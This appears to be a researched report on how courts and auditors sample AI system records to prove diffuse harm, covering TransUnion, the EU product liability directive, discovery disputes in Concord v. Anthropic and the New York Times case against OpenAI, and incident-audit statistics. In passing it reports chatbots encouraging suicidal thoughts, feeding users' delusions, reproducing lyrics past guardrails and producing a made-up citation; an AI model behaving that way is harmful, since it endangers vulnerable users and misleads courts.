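With the brokerage chatbot, the exposed group would be all 20,000 customers. Paying each of them a fixed $1,000 would cost the firm $20 million for $1 million of harm. Paying each $50 would match the total harm, but the legislature would have to know the average loss in advance, and that average would vary from one system to the next.

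### TransUnion and the unharmed class member

In the United States, federal courts may refuse to award such payments even when Congress has provided for them. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold businesses an alert that flagged customers whose names matched a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Its software compared only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of the alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained one. The jury awarded them about $7,300 each, more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

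The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that every class member must have suffered a concrete harm to recover damages in federal court. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 members to businesses, and those members had suffered something close to defamation. The alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files, which he compared to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. A risk of harm can justify an injunction, he wrote, but does not by itself justify damages.

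Kavanaugh also imagined a law giving every American $100 from any business that breaks any pollution rule anywhere. He wrote that Congress could not authorize unharmed people to sue under it in federal court. A federal statute that awarded a fixed sum to everyone who had used a biased AI system might face the same objection.

The ruling makes proportional damages difficult too. The two sides had agreed on how many reports had gone out, so the Court could separate the harmed from the unharmed. The brokerage has no list of who was harmed, and at least on the simplest reading of the example, 4,000 of the 5,000 customers lost nothing. In TransUnion, the 6,332 argued that the company had probably sent many of their reports to lenders at other times, because they had all asked for copies of their files, which people mostly do when they are about to borrow. The Court called this a serious argument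 but thought the inference too weak to show that any particular number of reports had gone out. A survey might have supplied the number, but it would not have shown which members to pay.

Plaintiffs still have possible ways around the ruling. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, which requires a plaintiff to have a personal stake in the case. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in dissent that such class actions could now go to those courts. The Court also left open whether every member must show harm before a judge certifies a class. It agreed to decide a similar question in 2025 but dismissed the case without answering it.

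Customers could also argue that getting advice from a conflicted adviser was itself the harm, which would mean all 5,000 were harmed. Kavanaugh's test is whether a harm resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognized, and courts have long let a client recover a disloyal agent's secret profits without proving a loss. Rejected applicants might say they lost the chance to compete on equal terms, as the Workday plaintiffs do.

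Job applicants may find some support in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), which let a congressman challenge the counting of late-arriving mail ballots without showing that it would cost him the election. The Court reasoned, "Win or lose, candidates suffer when the process departs from the law." But it tied this to the special position of candidates, who spend time and money seeking to represent the public, and the case was not about damages. A job applicant would be asking courts to extend that reasoning a long way.

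Europe has a similar argument about data protection. Arpali (2026), in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages*, describes a tension between effective redress and the principle that a mere infringement does not automatically lead to compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice nevertheless treated the loss of control over personal data as damage in the Facebook case. A commentary published by Transformative Private Law treats the exposure of someone's medical data without consent as a harm to her dignity, and the identity theft or anxiety that may follow as further harms. Everyone exposed is a victim if exposure itself counts as a harm. Otherwise, the court must still determine who suffered the later losses.

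### The EU's presumptions of defect and cause

A lawmaker can also change who has to prove the cause without changing the definition of harm. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does this for products, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. The injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The corrected text, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, and manufacturers cannot exclude their liability by contract.

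A claimant still starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she makes a plausible case, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused her damage if the damage is typical of that defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

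Suppose the 300 patients whose cancers the screening tool missed prove that it was defective. A court would probably presume that the tool caused each delayed diagnosis, because missed cancers usually lead to delays. The manufacturer could then rerun each scan through a sound tool and show that 120 of the patients would have had the same delay anyway. The presumption leaves this work to the manufacturer, which has the software and the money to do it. If the manufacturer cannot do it reliably, it pays all 300 patients, two-thirds more than it should.

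The overpayment could be much larger when the effect is weak. If a defect raises the rate of some illness by 25 percent and courts presume causation for every patient, the company pays five times the harm it did. It pays nothing if courts accept the 80 percent chance that something else caused each illness as a rebuttal. The directive does not specify how probable "likely" is, or whether a company can rebut the presumption with group statistics alone, so national courts will have to decide and may disagree.

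The directive also leaves out much of the diffuse harm that AI causes. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological damage, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability, so neither the brokerage's customers nor rejected job applicants could bring claims under the directive.

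The table shows what the firm would pay in the brokerage example if a country applied each approach to financial losses. The real loss is $1 million.

| Approach | People paid | Payment each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proportional damages | 5,000 | $200 | $1 million |
| Presumed causation, if the firm cannot rebut it | 5,000 | $1,000 | $5 million |
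| Fixed sum for exposure | 20,000 | $1,000 | $20 million |

Market-share liability has no row because only one firm is involved.

### Wrongs that exist only in aggregate

In the brokerage example, 1,000 real victims exist but nobody can find them. Other wrongs have no individual victims in the usual sense. Suppose a company trains a language model on books by 100,000 little-known authors without permission, and the law entitles them to the profit it made from their work. Removing any one book would not affect the model's quality or earnings, but removing all of them would make it too bad to sell. Each author's claim is therefore worth nothing by itself, although together the books account for all of the company's profit. Similarly, one person's data may reveal little, while millions of people's records let a company infer private facts about anyone.

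Sampled adjudication gives the wrong answer here. If a court tried the claims of 100 randomly chosen authors, each would lose, and extending that result to the whole group would value its claim at zero. The relevant evidence would come from an experiment in which the company, or an expert with access to its data, trained smaller versions of the model without the authors' books and measured how much worse they performed.

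Even a clear result would leave open how to divide the profit. If the profit is $50 million, an equal split gives each author $500. But a second group, such as newspaper publishers, may be able to show that the company couldn't sell the model without their articles either. Each group could then claim the full $50 million, for a total of $100 million, twice what the company earned.

Existing law has no general rule that gives a group a claim when none of its members has one. Even in a class action for an injunction, the named plaintiffs need valid claims of their own. Unjust enrichment, the doctrine behind claims to a wrongdoer's profits, grew out of flexible remedies, so judges could perhaps recognize a group claim there without new legislation. In other areas, a legislature would probably have to create a group claim, or let a public body or a private person sue on the public's behalf. The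 Anthropic settlement avoided this difficulty partly because copyright law sets a minimum payment for each registered book.

### What would settle the question

Part of the disagreement is about facts that experts could measure. They could run each brokerage customer's data through ten acceptable neutral chatbots many times and record how often the customer gets the costly recommendation. If 900 of the 5,000 customers almost never get it, those 900 are victims by any reasonable standard, and a court can award them full compensation. If nearly everyone gets it about one time in five, there is no separate group of victims to identify, and all the customers lost the same thing, a somewhat better chance of honest advice. Real systems probably fall between these extremes, and the answer may differ for hiring, lending and medicine. The test would be possible only if companies kept the old model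 and the customers' data.

Whether a worse chance is itself an injury is a legal question that measurement can't answer. US states can answer it for their own courts by statute, as Illinois did for fingerprints. Federal courts would have to rule on whether someone who faced a biased system and got the bad outcome has suffered a concrete harm when there is an 80% chance that she would have got it anyway.

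## Can anyone obtain a fair sample of what an AI system did?

Sampling what an AI system did depends on records, and the company that ran the system usually holds them. Tyson Foods had no record of the disputed minutes its workers spent putting on protective gear, but the workers' expert could still film people doing it. Nobody can now observe what a chatbot told its users last year. The company's logs are often the only evidence, and the company stands to lose money if they show harm.

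The most detailed public dispute over such a sample comes from a copyright case, Concord Music Group v. Anthropic. Music publishers sued the AI developer in October 2023 over the lyrics of about 500 songs. They say Anthropic copied the lyrics to train its chatbot, Claude, and that Claude repeats them to people who ask. The harm they allege falls on a few large companies that own the songs and can afford to sue, rather than on millions of people. But the court needed a way to estimate how often something rare happened in a huge number of private conversations, and the same method would work for estimating how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

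### The order to draw a sample

In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" of Claude conversations from September 22, 2023 to March 22, 2024 (*Order Resolving Discovery Disputes*, 2025). Both sides agreed that evidence of how people typically use Claude could be relevant, but searching all the records for it was impractical. The sample had to include conversations from before and after the lawsuit began and keep each prompt together with Claude's answer.

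She also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the six months of records. Anthropic would draw the sample itself, so without this rule it could have seen the results and then called the sample unrepresentative. The rule did not bind the publishers, who had no access to the full set of records.

Van Keulen let Anthropic replace users' names with codes but made it keep a key linking the two. In August 2025 the publishers asked for the names of people who had used Claude to get lyrics, and a judge refused (Eslinger, 2025, *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case*). Codes are enough to estimate how often something happened, but paying the people affected would require the key.

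### How many records are enough

The March order did not set a sample size. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, pointed out that statisticians use "statistical significance" for the result of a test and not for a sample. She took the judge to mean a sample large enough to estimate how often users asked for lyrics. In the *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025), she gave the standard formula for a very large set of records:

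n = z²(1 − p)/(p r²)

Here n is the sample size, z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, p is the expected prevalence, and r is the relative margin of error. Both sides used a prevalence of 0.006 percent, or six lyric requests in every 100,000 records. With r at 25 percent, the top of the fraction is 3.84 and the bottom is 0.00006 × 0.0625, which gives 1,024,365 records. Anthropic rounded this to 1 million. The publishers wanted r to be 5 percent.

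| | Relative margin | Size from the formula | Size proposed or ordered | Lyric requests expected in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 1.02 million | 1 million | 60 |
| Court | 11.3% | 5.01 million | 5 million | 300 |
| Publishers | 5% | 25.6 million | 24.5 million | 1,470 |

The last column explains most of the dispute. For a rare event, the relative margin is close to 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of times the event appears in the sample. The court's 5 million records should contain about 300 lyric requests, which gives a relative margin of 11.3 percent. The other 4,999,700 records add almost nothing to the precision, but the 300 can't be found unless someone hands over all the records.

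The publishers asked for 24.5 million records, about 4 percent fewer than the formula gives. They probably applied a standard correction for samples that make up a noticeable share of all the records. It divides the formula's sample size, n, by 1 + n/N, where N is the total number of records. This turns 25.6 million into 24.5 million if the dataset held roughly 570 million records. That total fits Chen's description of "hundreds of millions", but the exact number is under seal, so this is an inference.

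In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers argued that one prevalence figure could not cover everything they wanted to study, because some events, such as an Anthropic founder using Claude to look up their lyrics, were rarer than ordinary lyric requests. But a bigger sample is a poor way to find a single conversation. If there were 570 million records, a sample of 24.5 million would include any particular one only about 4 percent of the time. A keyword search does this better, and van Keulen had already ordered one for records in which "lyrics" appeared within 20 words of the title of one of the songs.

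Anthropic replied that the publishers were contradicting themselves, because their complaint alleged that "literally millions" of records contained the word "lyric", yet they were now treating lyric requests as extremely rare. At the assumed prevalence of 0.006 percent, 570 million records would contain only about 34,000 requests. Both statements could be true, since people also ask Claude to write new lyrics or explain old ones. But the prevalence depends heavily on what counts as a lyric request, and nobody had measured it before choosing the sample size. A random pilot of 100,000 records would have found about six requests at the assumed prevalence and about sixty if the prevalence were ten times higher. If it were ten times lower than assumed, a sample of 5 million records would contain only 30 requests, and the relative margin of error would be about 36 percent.

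Van Keulen decided the matter in May 2025, in the same court's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). The publishers' expert had accepted relative margins from 5 to 25 percent and Chen from 10 to 50 percent, so both accepted 10 to 25 percent. The judge chose a margin near the strict end of that shared range after weighing the burden on Anthropic. Statistics narrowed the choice, but settling on a sample of 5 million required a judgment about how much precision was worth that burden.

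Anthropic also damaged its own case by citing an article with a made-up title and authors in the paragraph where Chen defended the 25 percent margin. Its lawyers explained that they had used Claude to format the citation and that the link led to a real article. Van Keulen struck the paragraph, doubted that a careful manual check could have missed the error, and said the error weakened the credibility of the whole declaration. But the formula is standard, and the 1,024,365 figure, which came from another paragraph, is correct.

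### Before and after the lawsuit

The publishers had proposed taking records from fixed days before and after they sued. Chen objected that those days might not be typical, partly because the publishers' own investigators could have been testing Claude then. Van Keulen ordered random samples of 2.5 million records each from the 27 days up to the lawsuit and the 156 days after it.

Equal halves are good for comparing the two periods, but simply combining them can misstate the overall rate. In an invented example, 15 percent of all the records come from before the lawsuit, and lyric requests fall from 100 per million records to 50 per million afterwards. The combined sample would show 75 per million, about 30 percent more than the 57.5 found by weighting each period by its real share.

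The publishers' own tests were harder to deal with. The publishers had produced about 4,700 records from their investigation by May 2025, and some of these could turn up in the sample. Suppose there were 80 million records from before the lawsuit, and 4,000 of them were the publishers' tests. The sample takes one record in 32 from that period, so it would contain about 125 tests. At the assumed prevalence, it would also contain about 150 relevant requests from real users. Counting both together would nearly double the apparent rate.

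In October 2025 van Keulen ordered the publishers to say how many of their own records were in the sample, how many had produced lyrics, and how many had not. The two sides then argued over a separate set of about 15,000 records, which Anthropic had found by searching for the songs' titles and lyrics. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the publishers said these were not a "sample" in any sense. They were right, because the search selected records that mentioned the songs, so nobody can use the set to calculate how common such records are. Anthropic answered that the publishers still meant to use the set to show that Claude's guardrails against repeating lyrics had failed, and it wanted to know how many of the publishers' own tests in the set had not produced lyrics.

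When Van Keulen returned to the subject in December, she reasoned that publishers who relied on their successful tests had to let Anthropic learn "the denominator", the total number of tests they had run, according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026). She ordered them to hand over every prompt their investigators and client witnesses had used after the lawsuit began, including those that failed, but not the prompts their lawyers had written. She required only statistics for tests run before the lawsuit. The same principle would help in any case about a chatbot, because ten dangerous answers in twelve attempts are very different evidence from ten in twelve thousand.

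The publishers may not need the sample to win. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says that Claude gave the publishers' investigators exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs, and argues that giving a copy to an investigator is enough to infringe. The court scheduled a hearing on both sides' motions for October 21, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*. If the publishers are right about the law, one copy of each song proves their claim. A regulator asking how many people a chatbot has harmed cannot rely on investigators' tests, because they show what a system can do, not how often it does it to ordinary users.

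### Keeping 500 million records

The publishers sued again on January 28, 2026, and the new case covers more than 20,000 songs. In July a judge ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and outputs, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). Half are a random selection from before January 28 and half from between then and March 24. Anthropic must also keep every record from that time that contains certain search terms.

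This is a hundred times as many records as in the earlier sample, but Anthropic only has to store them, not hand them over. At the earlier prevalence of 0.006 percent, they would include about 30,000 lyric requests. The parties can therefore put off the argument about sample size until they know more, without losing the evidence. Combining random records with search matches also makes sense, because the random records support estimates and the search terms catch rare conversations that a random draw would probably miss.

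Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the claim that Claude still reproduces the publishers' lyrics, arguing that the new complaint "lacks even a single example". Large publishers can easily produce an example by typing in a request, but a job applicant has no such way to test the software that rejected her.

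### Deleted conversations

A random sample can still mislead if the conversations that matter most are missing from the records. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang raised this possibility in New York, where The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. She suggested that someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete the conversation. In May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and asked the parties how to find out whether the deleted chats differed from the others.

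The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Order Re Conversation Data Sampling* (2025) sets out OpenAI's offer to compare two samples of conversations. OpenAI would draw a test sample from all the conversations in one month and a control sample that left out temporary chats and chats users had deleted. Each would contain 5 million rows, a size based on the formula and figures in the Concord case. OpenAI would then count how often the publishers' names, their web addresses and the word "paywall" appeared in the prompts of each sample. If the publishers did not claim a material difference, the preservation order would end.

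The Concord figures were meant for estimating one rate, and comparing two rates can take more data. Suppose one chat in ten is deleted or temporary, and the search terms appear in six of every 100,000 other chats. The control sample would contain about 300 matches. If the terms were twice as common in the deleted and temporary chats, the test sample would contain about 330, because nine-tenths of it would be ordinary chats. Chance could easily produce a gap of 30. Comparing equally large samples of deleted or temporary chats and ordinary chats would give about 600 matches against 300, too large a gap to attribute to chance. Comparing the test and control samples would work better if the search terms were more common, as the names of big newspapers may well be. At ten times the rate, the gap would be about 300, nearly four times its standard deviation.

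In October 2025 the two sides agreed to narrow OpenAI's duty to preserve data. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* describes an end date for that duty and limits by user group and location.

### Twenty million chats

The publishers also wanted to read some of the tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. According to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), they asked for 120 million in July 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted, reserving the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI instead offered to search the 20 million for terms connected with the publishers' works and hand over only the matches, which it said would better protect users' privacy.

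Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. She reasoned that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defense. She thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of personal details, and an existing court order restricting what the parties may do with the data. On January 5, 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders, holding that no rule required her to choose the least burdensome method. He was reviewing her rulings for error, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", so another judge could reasonably decide differently.

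There is a good statistical reason to distrust a filter that the defendant designs. Suppose 1,000 of the 20 million chats reproduce an article, and the search terms find only 600 because nobody mentions the newspaper in the other 400. The publishers would see the 600 and not know how many were missed. If OpenAI had also handed over a random million of the chats that did not match, the publishers would have found about 20 more copied articles and could have estimated the total at about 1,000, give or take 180. This compromise would have exposed a twentieth as many conversations as handing over all 20 million, but it would have been less useful for the fair use question, which depends on what people use ChatGPT for in general.

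The loss of privacy from a sample grows in proportion to its size, while the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of that size. The publishers first wanted six times as many chats, which would have cut the margin of error by a factor of about 2.4. Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described her illness, her employer and her town.

### Why proof stays in private hands

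Music and newspaper publishers got their samples after months of argument between experienced lawyers, which most people cannot afford. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied disputes over access to AI and other automated systems in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, and found that many claims stall before trial. Claimants have to justify their requests for evidence, but the information they need to do so is often in the evidence they are requesting. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof".

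By one count, a company usually has seven things that a claimant lacks: the model, its data, its documentation, the logs of how people use it, expertise, computing power, and the tools to run tests. The last three get less attention but can matter just as much. In the New York case, OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which the publishers' lawyers could search its training data. The Times's side had spent more than 150 hours on the search when programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines. Each side blamed the other.

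In 24 criminal proceedings where defendants asked for the source code of TrueAllele, software that interprets DNA evidence, courts refused 21 times. In one case where the defendant succeeded, his lawyers could point to a similar program whose code a court had already opened up. An audit of that program had found an undocumented design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Source code is different from a sample of logs, though, and judges in the Concord and OpenAI cases did order samples.

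Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges. The judge first decides whether the claimant is unable to prove her case with what she has but could prove it with the company's access. If so, the judge compares the ratio of benefit to company risk for the access she wants with the same ratio for the least access that would let her reproduce the basis of her claim. If the ratio for her request is at least as high, the company may then offer a substitute that is equally useful and has a ratio no lower than that of her request. A company that cares most about secrecy could refuse access and let the jury assume that the withheld evidence was unfavorable to it.

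For a hiring case, they suggest that the minimum might be the ability to run test applications through the software, information about how the employer uses it, and possibly a sample of real applications. Any sample would need to include the relevant information about applicants. According to Workday, the data that Mobley's side had obtained did not include applicants' ages, and a larger sample without ages would not solve that problem.

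The second step would be hard to apply because it measures the benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access on her own, and no amount of money would let her recreate what users typed last year. A ratio can also favor a small request over a more useful one. If the minimum access is worth $200,000 and puts $10,000 at risk, its ratio is 20. A larger request worth $1 million that puts $100,000 at risk has a ratio of 10 and fails, although its net benefit is nearly five times as large.

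Cen and colleagues are right that one kind of access can often substitute for another, and this could settle many disputes. Substitution works less well for measuring prevalence. An expert who can question a chatbot freely can measure how often it gives a bad answer to a particular question. To work out how many people got bad answers, she also needs to know how often people ask that question, which only the logs show.

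Claimants can sometimes collect their own sample. Two Black homeowners suing the insurer State Farm cite a 2021 survey in which white homeowners were almost a third more likely than Black homeowners to have their claims processed within a month. A survey like this can show a gap without the company's help, but it cannot show that software caused the gap, and State Farm says its employees decide each claim.

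### Records that nobody kept

A company can also lose its records or never create them. In Mehrara v. Canada, a visa applicant challenged a decision made with the help of Chinook, a tool that condenses applications into rows of a spreadsheet for immigration officers. The government deleted the spreadsheets every day, and the applicant could not find out whether the layout had influenced the officer. In Tyson Foods, wage law put the burden of missing records on the employer that should have kept them, but no general rule does the same for AI.

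In American courts, the duty to preserve evidence normally begins when a party should expect a lawsuit. That works for music publishers, who complain early, but it works badly for harm spread across many people, because the victims often don't know that anything happened and so nobody warns the company to stop deleting evidence. The EU's AI Act will require businesses that use high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but Mobley's lawsuit against Workday has lasted more than three years.

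Storing every conversation forever would create a privacy risk. A company could instead keep a random one in every thousand conversations for several years, with names replaced by codes. With a billion conversations a year, that would leave a million, enough to estimate to within 25 percent the rate of anything that happens in more than about six of every 100,000 conversations.

### Appeals are not a sample of denials

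Without the company's records, claimants rely on the cases that come to light, which can be far from a fair sample. In Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, for example, patients and their families say the insurer used a tool called nH Predict to cut off care in nursing homes and similar places after hospital stays. They allege that about 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal.

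Suppose there were 100,000 denials, which would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients decide for themselves whether to appeal, so the 200 appeals are not a random sample. If they were, the error rate for all denials would be 90 percent, give or take about four points. Because nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials, the appeals alone show only that the error rate is somewhere between 0.18 percent, if all the others were correct, and 99.98 percent, if all were wrong.

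The bias could go either way. People with strong cases, or with a doctor willing to help, may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90 percent too high an estimate. Cen and colleagues point out that elderly patients may die before they can contest a decision or may not know how. If the sickest patients are the least able to appeal, the appeals leave out some of the worst mistakes. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, because patients can send in new records.

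A random sample of 400 denials would be far more informative than all the appeals ever filed. If independent doctors reviewed those patients' files, the error rate they found would be within five percentage points of the true one, apart from any mistakes they made in labeling the cases. UnitedHealth has the list of denials needed to draw the sample.

The court let the patients' contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth's policies promised that doctors would make the decisions, and the company says the tool only guided them. Whether doctors did make the decisions is easier to test by sampling, because an expert could take the same 400 denials and check how often the doctor departed from the tool's prediction. The company's account would look plausible if that happened in 120 cases, but would be hard to believe if it happened in only two. Neither result would show which patients should have stayed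 in care.

### How outsiders could check a sample

A neutral expert could test some doubts about a defendant's sample by drawing a second one directly from the company's database and comparing the two. If each sample should contain about 300 lyric requests, the counts would rarely differ by more than about 50 by chance. A count of 200 in the company's sample and 300 in the expert's would be evidence of a problem with one of the draws.

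The publishers' test prompts offer an even easier check because the publishers know which conversations were theirs, though they have objected to disclosing much about the prompts. In the earlier example, about 125 of their 4,000 tests should appear in the sample, and chance would seldom move that number by more than about 22. If only 40 appeared, the sample would not be random. A regulator could do the same by having staff send ordinary-looking questions to a chatbot all year, then counting how many appear in the company's sample. The regulator would need to know the total number of conversations in each period, which companies often keep secret. The check would also fail if the company could recognize the regulator's accounts.

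It is still unclear whether ordinary claimants can get a sample, because the plaintiffs who obtained samples in the Concord and OpenAI cases were large companies that could afford to fight for them. A court order giving the patients in Lokken a random sample of denials, or Mobley's side a random sample of scored applications with the applicants' ages, would be much better evidence that people with small claims can get samples.

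## What sampled adjudication teaches AI incident audits

Until someone regularly samples AI systems' records, most public knowledge of AI harm will come from news stories and court cases, which cover only harms that someone noticed and could complain about.

### Why reported incidents are not a sample

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) collected 559 US federal court opinions in which AI mattered to the dispute and compared them with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. The database held just under 1,000 incidents when they copied it in March 2026.

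| Subject | Court opinions | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, patents and other intellectual property | 135 (24%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 22 (4%) | 147 (15%) |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | No matching category | 84 (8.5%) |
| System failures and limitations | No matching category | 261 (26%) |

Another 217 opinions concerned the use of AI in the litigation itself, usually because a party filed AI-written documents. Without those, discrimination makes up about 6 percent of the remaining opinions, still less than half its share of the incidents.

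Yu and colleagues think the law explains much of the gap. A copyright owner can sue under a detailed statute, while other people may have signed an arbitration clause or be unable to show a concrete injury. In Force v. Facebook, a federal appeals court threw out claims that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post. The court never decided whether the algorithm had caused harm.

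The counts are rough. GPT-5 sorted most of the opinions, and the researchers checked 50 by hand. One lawsuit can also produce several opinions, and the search could miss opinions that say "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence". The database is biased too, because it relies on news reports, which favor dramatic events over slow or scattered harm. Since both collections are skewed, comparing them shows that they differ but doesn't reveal the true mix of AI harms.

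A rising number of incidents is just as hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that it can mean more harm per use, more use, or more reporting. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published rates and other public data, they estimated that there were actually 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations in which users sought this support grew from about 4 million to 12 million. So the number of database entries rose sixfold, while the estimated share of conversations in which the chatbot failed in this way fell from about 60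 percent to 33 percent.

The 4 million figure is probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues took their failure rates from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, which OpenAI had chosen because its models were likely to handle them badly. Error rates on tests like these do not represent average traffic, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

Researchers who collect cases directly run into the same problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 accounts, 95 from users and 90 from other people, mostly relatives and partners. Four mention a death by suicide. About 68 percent involved ChatGPT, but that may only reflect how many people use it. Accounts like these help an auditor decide what to look for, but they don't show how often harm occurs.

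### Define the harm before looking

The result of an audit can depend more on the definition of harm than on the sample. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They got 0.21 percent when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90 percent, 23 times as many, when they counted every conversation that touched on mental health. Both definitions are reasonable, so an auditor who picks one after seeing the results can get whichever answer she wants. She should publish the definition before she draws the sample.

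Mengesha and colleagues suggest a template for this: "Among [group] exposed to [risk], how many [harmful events] happen in [period]?" To fill in the blanks, the auditor has to separate the problems users already had from what the chatbot did. People in distress would use a chatbot even if all its answers were perfect, so counting distressed users does not measure the harm it caused.

She also has to choose whether to count users or messages, and over what period. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts. A weekly share doesn't convert easily into a yearly one. If the same people show signs every week, the yearly share is also 0.15 percent, but if different people do each week, it is nearly 8 percent.

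Some harm shows up only over weeks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of 19 people whose chats with AI had fed delusions, about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations, or an average of 250 conversations each. A reviewer who saw one message might notice nothing wrong. To find this kind of harm, an auditor should sample people rather than messages and read each person's conversations over several weeks, which intrudes much more on their privacy than reading single messages.

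### List every record

Deleted chats, the concern in the New York case against OpenAI, are only one source of missing records. OpenAI has described a check in which AI models search past conversations for users who become more upset as they talk, but it covers only users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. People with the most private problems may be the most likely to opt out. If a fifth of conversations are excluded and harm is three times as common in them, an audit that measures a harm rate of 0.10 percent in the rest would understate the overall rate, which is 0.14 percent.

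An auditor should report how many records are missing and why, rather than replace them with others, as the lawyers in the Marcos case did with claimants. The company could also run the same automatic count on the excluded conversations and hand over only the totals, so that nobody reads the conversations.

### Draw at random, then weight

Serious harm is rare and tends to cluster, so reviewers of a simple random sample would mostly read harmless conversations. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a month, and 100,000 of them are high-risk because they mention self-harm. An auditor samples 5,000 from the high-risk group and 5,000 from the other 9.9 million. Reviewers find 250 harmful answers in the high-risk sample and none in the other.

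Dividing 250 by 10,000 gives a rate of 2.5 percent, or 250,000 harmful answers a month. That is far too high, because high-risk conversations make up half the sample but only 1 percent of the total. Each sampled high-risk conversation represents 20 in the total, so the right estimate for that group is 5,000 harmful answers, give or take about 600. With a simple random sample of 10,000, she would have found about five harmful answers, and the margin of error would have been nearly as large as the estimate.

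### The rule of three

Finding no harmful answers among 5,000 ordinary conversations doesn't mean there were none in the 9.9 million. If the true rate is p, a random sample of n records has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), of containing no harm at all. That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So after finding nothing in n records, an auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about

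3/n

If an auditor finds no harmful answers in a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Across 9.9 million conversations, that rate would mean 5,940 harmful answers, so the ordinary group could contain more of them than the high-risk group. To bring the limit below 600, the auditor would need to check about 50,000 ordinary conversations and find none. The sample of 21 in Duran was also too small to give a precise estimate.

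OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave in real use using at least about 200,000 conversations per model. If a behavior never appears in 200,000 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as one in about 67,000. On a service with a billion conversations a week, that could mean 15,000 cases a week.

The rule also assumes independent draws. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from only about 130,000 users. If a harm can occur in any conversation, finding none in that sample would put the limit at about three per million conversations. If it instead affects some users in every conversation and others in none, the sample is effectively 130,000 people, and finding no cases would put the limit at about 23 per million users.

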